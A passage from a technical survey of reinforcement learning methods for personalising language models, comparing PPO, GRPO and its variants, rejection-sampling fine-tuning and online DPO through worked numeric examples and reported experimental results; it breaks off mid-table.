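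Schulman and colleagues also tested an adaptive penalty, which could help. It halves β when the divergence after an update is well below a target and doubles β when the divergence is well above it. If both users had the same target, β would tend to settle about three times higher for the second user. This would cancel the difference in scale, whether or not that difference was real.

The value network is another difficulty, and Thonet and colleagues consider it a poor fit for so little data. A questionnaire supplies only a few dozen prompts, however many responses the judge scores. The value network also has to learn the arbitrary constant that an ordinary reward model adds to its scores for each prompt, and learning it for one prompt doesn't help with the next. If it predicted −1 for the question about civil engineering, all four answers, even D, would have positive advantages.

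PPO also has many settings, including ε, β, γ, λ, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and separate learning rates for the policy and the value network. A developer can't easily tune all of these for each user, because the user's choices held back for testing would be too few to distinguish good settings from lucky ones. In the FaST experiments, PPO with an ordinary reward model helped far more on one of the two datasets than on the other.

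### Sharing one policy among many users

Cao and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training one 1.7-billion-parameter model for 256 simulated users. Each user has an embedding, equivalent to ten extra tokens in front of the prompt. After a response, the user has a fixed probability of giving written feedback and a score. Otherwise, the model predicts the score, and PPO trains on the prediction. All users score on the same scale, which the researchers compress to four levels. The reward is this score if the response completes the task and zero otherwise.

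The system trained on 51 interactions per user and was then tested on new tasks involving preferences that had already come up. The table shows average results out of 10 when users gave feedback half the time.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.36 |
| Untrained model with a written user profile in the prompt | 3.65 |
| PPO with the written profile | 4.47 |
| PPO with learned embeddings (COPE) | 4.69 |
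| COPE with past interactions in the prompt as well | 5.23 |

PPO therefore produced a much larger gain than replacing the profile with an embedding did. But a version that trained the policy only on real feedback, without predicted scores, scored 3.36, less than the untrained model with a profile. That version also left the embeddings at their random starting values, so the lack of predicted scores explains only part of the drop. Ignoring ties, the predicted scores ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the user about 73% of the time. The same language model simulated the users and judged whether each task was complete. Only one human annotator checked response quality, and that annotator preferred COPE to PPO with a written profile.

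Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, applied PPO to conversations in which the system starts with no information about the user. GPT-4o-mini played users with profiles covering age, interests, personality and similar traits, and revealed them gradually. At each turn, the policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote down its current guess at the profile and then a reply. The reward had two parts:

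- The *profile reward* was twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in the guessed and true profiles. A guess of four items, three of them correct, about a user with eight items would earn 6/12, or 0.5.
- The *response reward* was 1 if GPT-4o-mini judged the reply natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 if it failed on any of these.

The trained PPO policy passed the evaluator's test in 73.4% of replies, averaged over ten turns with 74 simulated users. Offline DPO reached 45.3% and supervised fine-tuning 44.3%. PPO reached 66.2% with only the response reward and 45.5% with only the profile reward. When the researchers changed the user's profile at turn six, DPO fell from 71.6% to 25.7%, while the PPO policy fell only to 70.3% and reached 82.4% by turn nine.

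The results for individual turns are less clear evidence of personalisation. The PPO policy passed 62% of the time on the first turn, when the user had only said hello and revealed nothing personal. On that turn, DPO passed 7% of the time, and GPT-4o, prompted to critique and revise its replies, passed 14%. By turn five, DPO had reached 70%, close to the PPO policy's 73%, and GPT-4o had reached 89%. Much of PPO's higher average therefore probably came from learning a style of reply that the evaluator tended to pass. The evaluator, GPT-4o, applied the same five criteria as the training judge, which makes this more likely.

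PPO outperformed DPO in the later turns, where PPO kept improving and DPO declined. However, PPO was trained with simulated users of the same kind as those in the test, while DPO learned from a fixed dataset. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on live conversations than for choosing PPO over other online methods.

### GRPO: comparing candidates within a group

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) replaces the value network with a comparison between candidates. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the advantage of response i is

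Adv_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's scores ) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The method otherwise resembles PPO, with the same clipped ratio and a KL penalty in the objective.

If a group contains each of the four answers once, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.90 and the advantages are 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Tripling all the scores or adding ten points to each leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO removes differences of scale between users and the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The advantages still depend on the relative distances between scores. For the user who mainly dislikes the formal answer, they are 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73.

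GRPO can't give separate credit for brevity and humour within an answer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that, in general language-model training, methods with a value network learn more from the same number of samples than methods without one. Using the average reward of eight responses as the prediction for every position was too crude.

Another problem arises when the candidates' scores are nearly equal. Scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are slightly larger at the extremes than in the original example. Differences this small may be errors by the judge, but GRPO turns them into strong training signals. This is more likely in personalisation because candidates often differ little in what the user cares about.

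Comparing candidates only with one another can also reward personalisation that doesn't help. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) tries to prevent this by subtracting the reward of a non-personalised answer, but its formula, as printed, also subtracts the group mean. If two personalised answers earn 0.6 and 0.4 and the non-personalised answer earns 0.3, their advantages are −2 and −4, although both beat the non-personalised answer. Subtracting only the non-personalised answer's reward would give 3 and 1.

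### When users have different tastes

A developer who trains one shared policy also has to balance users' influence on it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, March 2026) argues that GRPO favours dominant preferences. Its method, P-GRPO, divides users into preference groups and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards each group has received. A response's advantage is its reward minus its group's running mean, divided by that group's running standard deviation.

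They illustrate the problem with rewards of 0 or 1. If responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time for three kinds of user, the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so users with intermediate success rates influence the policy most. But P-GRPO's formula gives the same averages in this example, because the running mean and standard deviation match those of a large set of candidates.

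GRPO and P-GRPO differ mainly when the set of candidates is small. With four candidates and a 90% success rate, all four get the same reward about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. At a 50% success rate, this happens only 12.5% of the time. Under P-GRPO, the model still learns from such sets because their rewards are compared with the group's past results. GRPO doesn't mix different users' tastes within a comparison, since all the candidates for a prompt are for the same user.

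The main experiment used MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million film ratings. An 8-billion-parameter model was given four films and had to pick the one a user watched next. The researchers grouped users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Correct choices | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO with one group for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
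| P-GRPO with random groups | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO with ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO scored 3.8 points higher than GRPO, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy dropped to 72.0% with random groups, which suggests that meaningful clusters caused most of the gain. In theory, random groups should perform the same as a single group for everyone, so the one-point difference between the two gives a rough idea of the noise. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues report a gain of only two points with four options, from 63.8% for GRPO to 65.8% for P-GRPO. More clusters helped up to a point, but with 50 the accuracy fell to 74.1% and the gap between clusters grew to 26.9 points, probably because some clusters had too little data.

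Choosing a film is also different from writing in a style someone likes. On three writing tasks with the same model, P-GRPO raised ROUGE-1 from 0.608 to 0.627 for synthetic music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 for book reviews and from 0.434 to 0.465 for descriptions of the next song a user would play. Language-model evaluators preferred its book reviews over GRPO's 67–75% of the time, but its song descriptions only 50–56% of the time. The book data had no user profiles, so the researchers grouped reviews by star rating. The clearest gain, on book reviews, therefore came from matching the tone of a rating rather than an individual's taste.

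*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) subtracts the mean score of the prompt's own candidates, as GRPO does, but divides by a standard deviation pooled over all users with the same preference. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.9, the nearly equal scores from before would give advantages of about 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, so judge noise would no longer dominate.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by |
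|---|---|---|
| PPO | The value network's prediction | Nothing, in the basic form |
| GRPO | The mean for this prompt's candidates | Their standard deviation |
| P-GRPO | The running mean for the user's group | The group's running standard deviation |
| PB-GRPO | The mean for this prompt's candidates | A standard deviation pooled over similar users |
| REINFORCE++ | The mean for the whole batch | The standard deviation for the whole batch |

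The experiment used conversations of up to eight rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 played 128 training users with 32 kinds of hidden preference, four users to each kind. One user was a design student, worn out by her father's comparisons with a successful cousin, who wanted someone to listen rather than advise. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, received her description but had to infer this preference. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored each conversation from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.70 counted as a success.

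On 100 new users, PB-GRPO succeeded 63.8% of the time, GRPO 54.6% and REINFORCE++ 38.5%. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they report a single training run for each method and no margins of error. If each method had 100 test conversations, the standard error of a difference would be about seven points, so PB-GRPO's nine-point lead over GRPO could be chance. Its 25-point lead over REINFORCE++ is too large to be explained by the sampling of conversations alone.

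REINFORCE++ did much worse than GRPO here. In the MovieLens experiment, however, a single running mean for everyone, which works in nearly the same way as REINFORCE++, did slightly better than GRPO. This is probably because the film questions were all alike, while some simulated users were much harder to please than others. A shared mean makes every response to an easy user look good and every response to a difficult one look bad. P-GRPO has a milder form of this weakness when prompts within a group vary in difficulty. It also wouldn't remove the arbitrary constants of an ordinary reward model, but this didn't affect the experiments above, which rewarded correctness and similarity to reference texts.

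A developer who trains a separate adapter for each user doesn't have to balance one user against another. PB-GRPO's pooled divisor could still help by combining several prompts from the same person.

### PPO and GRPO in current work

Most recent reinforcement learning work on personalisation uses GRPO or a close variant. The reinforcement learning baselines in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* are GRPO, a variant called GSPO, and PrLM, which uses GRPO with a personalised reward model. *P-GenRM* (2026) also uses a personalised judge's scores in GRPO, with DPO as the alternative. The judge reads the user's past preference pairs and scores each candidate, so the developer can train on personal scores without a value network.

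PPO is still used, however. Cao and colleagues published COPE, which uses it, in September 2026, and the Personalized RewardBench experiments used PPO to test judges. Researchers also continue to improve value networks for language models in general. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats value prediction as classification instead of regression, and lists value pretraining and group sampling among the refinements that developers now add to PPO. These refinements come mainly from training models to reason, where the reward can be based on one correct answer for everyone. A personal value network has much less data to learn from, so sharing the networks among 256 users, as COPE does, is more practical than training one for each person.

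## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: imitating the judge's favourites

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses the judge to choose example responses, then trains the policy to imitate them. One round has four steps:

1. The policy writes S candidates for each training prompt.
2. The judge ranks them.
3. The developer keeps the best candidate for each prompt and discards the rest.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to reduce −Σ log π(token), summed over the tokens of the responses kept.

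The updated policy generates the candidates for the next round. Step 4 uses the ordinary next-token loss of supervised fine-tuning, so the judge affects training only through its choice of examples.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper about training models to reason, shows that this loss fits the policy to the distribution of responses that survive the filter. A perfectly fitted policy would therefore match best-of-N with a single sample. The paper also points out that the policy can overfit a finite pool of samples. This is a serious risk in personalisation, because a 50-prompt questionnaire supplies only 50 winning responses per round.

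### Two rounds of best-of-four

In the civil engineering example, the best of four candidates is answer A with probability 0.68. If the policy learns to match the winners perfectly, it gives A with that probability after one round. In the second round, the probability that none of the four candidates is A is 0.32⁴, or about 0.01, so A's probability rises to 0.99.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
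|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Probability of B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| Probability of D | 0.25 | 0.004 | almost 0 |
| Average score | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.99 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.59 | 1.33 |

If F is the starting policy's probability of scoring no higher than some answer, one round of best-of-four changes it to F⁴ and a second changes it to F¹⁶. Two rounds are equivalent to best-of-16 and three to best-of-64, although no round samples more than four candidates per prompt. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round only makes the policy as good as best-of-N from the starting model. Repeating the loop improves it further.

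In the same calculation, the policy quickly loses variety. Its effective number of options, the exponential of its entropy, falls from 4 to 2.2 after one round and 1.06 after two. The basic loss has no KL penalty to stop this. With β = 1, the objective that balances reward against drift is 1.06 after one round, close to the best possible value of 1.13. After two rounds it is 0.66, lower than the untrained policy's 0.75. The number of rounds therefore controls drift much as β does in PPO, although real training fits the winners imperfectly, so the policy changes more slowly.

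A user who receives one response per question may not notice the lost variety. FaST, for example, sets the temperature to zero for its final responses. The loss matters more during training, because later rounds can improve the policy only if its candidates still differ.

*MusaCoder* (2026) reports such a collapse in a model that writes code for graphics processors. When the developers kept one correct response per prompt, the policy's entropy fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. They then grouped the correct programs by similarity, kept a varied pool of four to eight per prompt, and trained on a random selection from the pool in each pass.

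This remedy is harder to apply to taste, because several programs can be correct while a personal judge usually ranks one response first. Keeping more responses means accepting some that the judge likes less. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which is mainly about generating images and molecules, describes this as a choice of how many of the M samples to keep. In the four-answer example, keeping the best two of four candidates would raise A's probability to 0.47 in one round, compared with 0.68 when only the best is kept.

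### From RAFT to Llama

*BRiTE* (2025) relates RFT to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting a model, and lists versions for language models from 2021 onwards. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to human preferences and called it "reward ranked fine-tuning". The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already trained on the preferred responses in a public dataset of conversations. With 32 candidates per prompt, RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08.

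Human evaluators compared responses to 100 prompts and preferred RAFT's 66 times and this PPO model's 14 times, with 20 ties. RAFT's lead over PPO with a weaker KL penalty was smaller, at 44 to 32 with 24 ties. However, the comparison favoured RAFT because memory limits forced the researchers to train PPO with low-rank adapters, whereas RAFT adjusted all the weights. RAFT's responses were also about a fifth longer, which may have influenced the evaluators.

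Dong and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts PPO's penalty for drift from each score before ranking the candidates. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.1 reduced drift and lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Because selection uses only the order, the penalty has no effect on a prompt unless it changes which candidate comes first. After one perfect round in the four-answer example, A still comes first with β = 0.1. With β = 1, D, the formal answer, comes first because it has become so rare, and the next round would imitate it whenever the policy produced it.

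Meta used RFT on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), RFT was the only reinforcement method for the chat model until the fourth of five versions, after which Meta added PPO on top. The paper describes the two methods as differing in breadth and depth. RFT samples many responses per prompt from a fixed policy, while PPO samples one per prompt but updates the policy before sampling the next batch. Repeating RFT with the updated policy reduces this difference.

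The third version of the chat model trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures. A personalised policy could similarly lose skills if its training prompts cover only a few kinds of request.

Meta's developers also found that the best sampling temperature changes with training. For the tuned model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 candidates, so a fixed temperature may produce too little variety in later rounds. Meta was still using rejection sampling a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes choosing the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

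### Carrying the best response forward

Fresh candidates can be worse than those of the previous round, especially when S is small. If the policy writes B, C, C and D, the basic loop trains it on B, even if it wrote A in an earlier round. Thonet and colleagues prevent this in FaST by adding the previous round's best response to each new set of candidates. In the first round, they add the response the user chose in the questionnaire.

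This ensures that the judge's best score for each training prompt never falls from one round to the next. The policy's average score can still fall, since training may fit the examples poorly. The user's satisfaction can also fall if the judge is wrong.

The first round benefits most, because the user's choice is real evidence of their taste and may be in a style that the policy would rarely produce on its own. RFT then begins much like supervised fine-tuning on the user's choices, except that a new candidate replaces the user's choice whenever the judge scores the candidate higher. Some of these replacements will be mistakes, since the judge mispredicts some of the user's choices even on the questions it trained on.

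The safeguard can also speed up the loss of variety. If the user chose A in the questionnaire and no candidate scores higher, A wins every round. A model that fit the training data perfectly would then produce A with probability 1 after the first round, instead of 0.68. A judge's error can persist in the same way, because a response that the judge scored too highly stays in the training data until another response scores higher.

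### What the method ignores

RFT discards how far apart the scores are. The earlier user who mainly dislikes the formal answer likes C almost as much as A, but one perfect round of best-of-four still reduces C from 0.25 to 0.06.

RFT also does not use rejected candidates directly, and the candidate it selects can still be poor. If the policy writes D four times, RFT trains it on D, whereas an accurate value network in PPO would give all four responses a negative advantage. A minimum score would exclude such candidates, but an ordinary reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts.

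In return, the developer doesn't have to train a value network or deal with differences in reward scale between users. RAFT adds only four settings to the usual fine-tuning ones: the number of prompts per round, the number of candidates per prompt, the temperature and an optional KL penalty. The developer therefore has much less to tune for each user than with PPO.

Ranking may also make training less sensitive to random errors by the judge. When Dong and colleagues added noise to the reward model's scores, PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT stayed close to its noise-free results. Noise can make RFT imitate the second-best candidate, but with 32 candidates, the second-best is usually still much better than the average. This argument doesn't cover systematic errors, such as always favouring longer responses.

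RFT can also train a model on candidates that another model wrote. Dong and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose average reward was −1.23. Training it on its own best samples raised the average to 0.21, while training it instead on the best samples of a 7-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.74. For personalisation, another model's samples could therefore help train a small policy that cannot yet write in a user's style.

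### One response out of sixteen

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, argued that RFT makes too little use of the judge's scores. Their method also draws 16 candidates per prompt from the policy, but then trains with DPO on every pair in which one response scores clearly higher than the other. A typical threshold was a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.85, or a lead of about 1.7 points. In the civil engineering example, only the pair of A and D would pass.

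A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on prompts from two datasets. GPT-4 graded the model's responses on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which gives a score out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | First dataset: MT-Bench | First dataset: AlpacaEval | Second dataset: MT-Bench | Second dataset: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
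| RFT, one round | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| PPO | 5.22 | 69.2% | 4.95 | 65.2% |
| DPO on the best and worst candidates | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

On the first dataset, RFT made the model worse on MT-Bench and no better on AlpacaEval. Khaki and colleagues suggest that this was because RFT uses only one of the 16 responses, and that supervised fine-tuning may also have overfitted.

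The first reason cannot explain the whole result, because RFT also ignored the other 15 responses on the second dataset. There it beat PPO and came within one percentage point of DPO on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of about 2.7 points. With a reward model trained on more data, RFT again beat PPO on the second dataset, by 71.0% to 69.8%. RS-DPO did better than RFT in most of these comparisons, but RFT ran for only one round, and much of its strength comes from repeated rounds.

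### The case for filtering, from mathematics

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, gave repeated RFT a stronger test. They trained two models on maths problems, sampling four candidate responses per problem, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. The table shows average accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
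|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Repeated DPO on fresh pairs | 48.8% | not reported |
| RFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RFT with clipped updates | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RFT nearly matched PPO on the larger model. A variant the researchers call RAFT++ adds PPO's clipped probability ratio. Although it still trains only on winning responses, it came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models. Two of the researchers had led the work on RAFT, so they had a stake in its success, but they report fully tuning the competing methods.

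RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds, when GRPO overtook it. The entropy of the RAFT++ policy had fallen much more quickly, which fits the explanation that it stopped generating new solutions. Loosening the upper clipping limit kept the entropy higher and improved the later results.

The researchers also investigated why GRPO outperforms a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Removing problems on which every candidate answer was wrong produced the largest gain, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation added little. The results suggest that rejected responses help preserve variety, but that choosing the right training examples matters more than the exact update formula.

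These results apply only partly to personal taste. All correct answers to a mathematical problem receive the same reward, so RFT loses no information by treating them alike. The developer can also see when every attempt has failed and drop the problem. A personal reward model has no natural line between success and failure, so the filter that helped most in mathematics has no direct equivalent. The personal reward model's scores are also often wrong, and fine-tuning on the outputs it scores highest teaches the policy its mistakes.

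Other differences favour RFT. Rejected candidates in personalisation are often nearly as good as the winner, so lowering their probability could do harm. A developer with only a few dozen prompts per user also has little reason to train for hundreds of rounds, so only the early phase, when RFT learns quickly, may matter. However, that phase used 1,024 problems per round, and training on a small questionnaire could lead to overfitting well before it ends. RFT was among the best methods in FaST, and the mathematical results make it a serious competitor to PPO for personalisation, though they don't establish that it learns taste equally well.

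### Training on a user's own writing

In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a form of RFT to train one shared model for many users. Their method, REST-PG, adds a reasoning step in which the model summarises the user's preferences, interests, knowledge and writing style before it answers. They argue that useful evidence about a user may look irrelevant to the request. For example, a user who once mentioned having small children may want safety information when asking about room heaters.

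Training has two stages. First, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reads a prompt, some of the user's past texts and the text that the user actually wrote in response, and generates a suitable summary. The policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, learns to write this summary followed by the user's text. It then goes through three rounds of self-training:

1. The policy writes 32 outputs for each prompt, each with its own summary and response.
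2. The larger Gemma model scores how closely each response matches the user's own text, from 0 to 1. It ignores the summary.
3. Training keeps up to ten outputs per prompt that reach the threshold, and a new copy of the base model learns to imitate them.

A summary is therefore kept if it leads to a good response, whether or not it describes the user accurately. The user's text provides the personal standard, so the judge needs no other information about the user, and a fixed threshold is workable. The loss formally gives more weight to outputs with higher rewards, but the researchers set the threshold at 1.0, the top of the scale, so every output they kept had the same weight.

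They tested the method on the four tasks of LongLaMP, with five retrieved items from the user's history in each prompt. The scores measure similarity to the user's own text.

| Training | Emails | Abstracts | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.297 | 0.414 | 0.653 | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with summaries | 0.283 | 0.383 | 0.677 | 0.218 | 0.391 |
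| Self-training without summaries | 0.303 | 0.455 | 0.666 | 0.286 | 0.427 |
| REST-PG | 0.306 | 0.485 | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.455 |

REST-PG's average score was 14.5% higher than supervised fine-tuning's and 6.5% higher than that of self-training without summaries. The gain over supervised fine-tuning ranged from 3% on emails, which was not statistically significant, to 43% on Reddit posts. On average, summaries did not help until the policy had tried many of them and trained on those that led to high scores.

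In a one-round test, average performance rose and then fell as the number of outputs per prompt increased from 8 to 128. The researchers suggest that too much diversity among the high-scoring outputs can make training less effective. They also found that continuing from the model trained on the first summaries achieved, on average, only 96% of the performance of starting again from the base model. They believe a fresh start leaves the model freer to learn new ways of reasoning.

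REST-PG's 14.5% gain over supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the larger Gemma model served as both judge and evaluator, and REST-PG, unlike the baseline, had trained on that model's preferences. The 6.5% gain over self-training without reasoning is a fairer measure of the value of reasoning, since both policies used the same judge, though no people rated the outputs.

Scoring outputs by their similarity to a user's text also rewards correct guesses about content, not just a match to the user's taste. In one example, REST-PG correctly predicted that a researcher's new abstract would mention ImageNet, a well-known image dataset, because the researcher had used it before. Someone asking for help with an abstract might not want the model to guess which data they used.

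## Online DPO: training on fresh comparisons

Online DPO draws candidates from the policy as RFT does, but it trains on a losing candidate as well as a winning one. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more candidates for each training prompt.
2. The judge compares or ranks them.
3. The developer pairs a better candidate with a worse one.
4. An algorithm takes one or more steps on the DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next candidates.

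Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out this loop in its simplest form in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They sampled two responses per prompt, used a language model to pick the better one, and updated the policy on that pair. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out the language model's bias towards the first or second position. An earlier method, iterative DPO, used a reward model to label new responses.

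A prompted judge is easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues prompted theirs to prefer "helpful and short" responses, the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and with "helpful and very short" it fell to 40. Human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, though both remained above the untrained policy's 3.19. The raters had not asked for short answers, so we can't tell from their scores whether a user who had would have been happier.

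The researchers also considered having one real user judge the comparisons. In their experiments, the policy changed visibly only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, which they call far too many for one person to produce.

### One step with A over D

Suppose the policy writes A and D about civil engineering and the judge picks A. The policy still matches the reference model, so the loss is 0.693. With β = 1 and the step size of 0.5 from the PPO example, the gradient step adds 0.25 to A's raw score and subtracts 0.25 from D's.

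| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.316 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.246 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.192 |

The loss falls to 0.474. If the same pair comes up again, the step will be about a quarter smaller, because the policy now ranks the pair correctly.

The result of later rounds depends on whether the developer keeps the original reference model or replaces it with the latest policy after each round. Suppose β = 1, the judge picks winners at the Bradley–Terry rates, and training fits its choices perfectly. With a fixed reference model, A's probability stays at the optimum of 0.60 however many rounds follow. If the developer replaces the reference model, each round multiplies the probabilities by the exponential of the scores again. A's probability then reaches 0.84 after two rounds and 0.94 after three, which is the optimum for the user with tripled scores. Replacing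 the reference model therefore limits drift within each round but not over the whole of training.

### When both answers become less likely

In the table, each answer has its own raw score, so A can only gain from this step. But a real policy uses the same weights for all its responses. Two answers about civil engineering may share most of their phrases, and a step that makes those phrases less likely in D also makes them less likely in A.

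Let g_A and g_D be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise each one fastest. DPO moves the weights along g_A − g_D. For a small step, the log-probability of A therefore changes in proportion to

|g_A|² − g_A · g_D,

and that of D in proportion to g_A · g_D − |g_D|². If |g_A|² is 1, |g_D|² is 4 and g_A · g_D is 1.5, a step of size 0.1 lowers A's log-probability by 0.05 and D's by 0.25. A falls from 0.25 to 0.238 and D to 0.195. The gap has still grown, so the loss improves.

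*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It trained models on single prompts with one-token responses. When the preferred and rejected responses were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. The paper adds that displacement can be harmless if the probability moves to other good responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) studied whole responses and found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected test responses fell after DPO.

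Fresh sampling offers some protection against displacement. If probability moves to a bad response, that response will start to appear among the candidates, and the judge can reject it. Offline DPO doesn't sample new responses during training, so it can't detect the shift. Lambert mentions displacement as one possible reason why online methods do better than offline DPO.

### What it takes from the judge

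Compared with offline DPO, the loop adds a judge and the work of generating text, in return for training on the policy's current mistakes.

RFT and online DPO differ most when the candidates are poor. If all four candidates are graded D, RFT imitates D, while online DPO has no pair to train on and skips the prompt. If the grades are C, C, D and D, RFT imitates C, while online DPO raises C relative to D, so the policy also learns what to avoid.

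Online DPO needs only a ranking of responses, not the scores PPO requires, so it can use a judge that only compares responses, such as SynthesizeMe. However, it ignores how strongly one response is preferred over another. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to discarding this information when an AI judge can supply it. They instead use the judge's scores to weight supervised fine-tuning, and report that this gives better results than the method of Guo's team.

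### Which candidates to pair

When there are more than two candidates, the developer has to choose which pair to use, and that choice determines what the policy learns. The table shows how often each pair would arise in the civil engineering example if the judge always picked the higher-scoring answer.

| Pair | Two random candidates | Best of four against a random other | Best of four against worst |
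|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 12.5% | 19% | 43% |
| A over C | 12.5% | 19% | 20% |
| A over B | 12.5% | 19% | 5% |
| B over D | 12.5% | 10% | 20% |
| B over C | 12.5% | 10% | 5% |
| C over D | 12.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Same answer twice | 25% | 19% | 2% |

Pairing the best response with the worst wastes few prompts, but most of the resulting pairs prefer A to D, which differ in both humour and length. Pairs that prefer A to B isolate humour, and they appear almost four times as often when the rejected response is picked at random. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that, without ties, the two pairing methods lead to the same loss and differ only in how often each pair appears.

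Experiments suggest that a clear margin between the two responses helps, but that the widest margin is not the best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scored many responses per prompt and chose pairs by how far their scores lay from the mean. Llama 3 8B reached a 48.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the two responses lay two standard deviations above and below the mean, about three points more than when the best response was paired with the worst. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%. *AIR* (2025) also found that moderate margins, of two or three points on its judge's scale, worked better, with average results 1.3 points above those for small margins and 5.4 points above those for large ones. One plausible reason is that the highest and lowest of many scores are often the judge's errors. For personal judges, setting the margin in standard deviations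 also adapts it to each user's scale, which a fixed margin does not do.

More elaborate selection may not be worth the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a method that picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters, this method did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma 2B. With random pairs, some of that model's training runs collapsed, and with one judge its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, a drop that did not occur with selected pairs.

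### GAP-DPO: pairs for personal writing

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* starts from a different question, namely which pair's DPO step would most improve responses for this user. The improvement depends on how far the step points in the same direction as the gradient of the user's expected score. Computing that exactly would take a separate gradient for every candidate. The paper therefore assumes that the gradients of different responses are about equally long and nearly at right angles. What remains is a simple quantity for each pair,

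sigmoid(−z) · ( q(a) − q(b) ),

where q is the judge's score and z is β times the gap in implicit reward, estimated with an earlier or auxiliary model. The method, GAP-DPO, picks the pair with the highest value and never computes a gradient to do so.

The first factor shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If z is 2 for A over D and 0 for A over B, the values are 0.30 and 0.50, so GAP-DPO picks A over B despite the smaller difference in score. Under the simplifying assumption that the two gradients are equally long, a small DPO step cannot lower the chosen response's probability, so the rule cannot be used to identify pairs that would cause displacement.

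The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the texts of 50 users per task, then sampled ten candidate outputs per prompt. They judged the candidates by their overlap with the user's own text, measured with ROUGE. Most of the methods trained a single policy for all users, with examples of the user's writing in the prompt. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on new prompts.

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
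|---|---|---|---|---|
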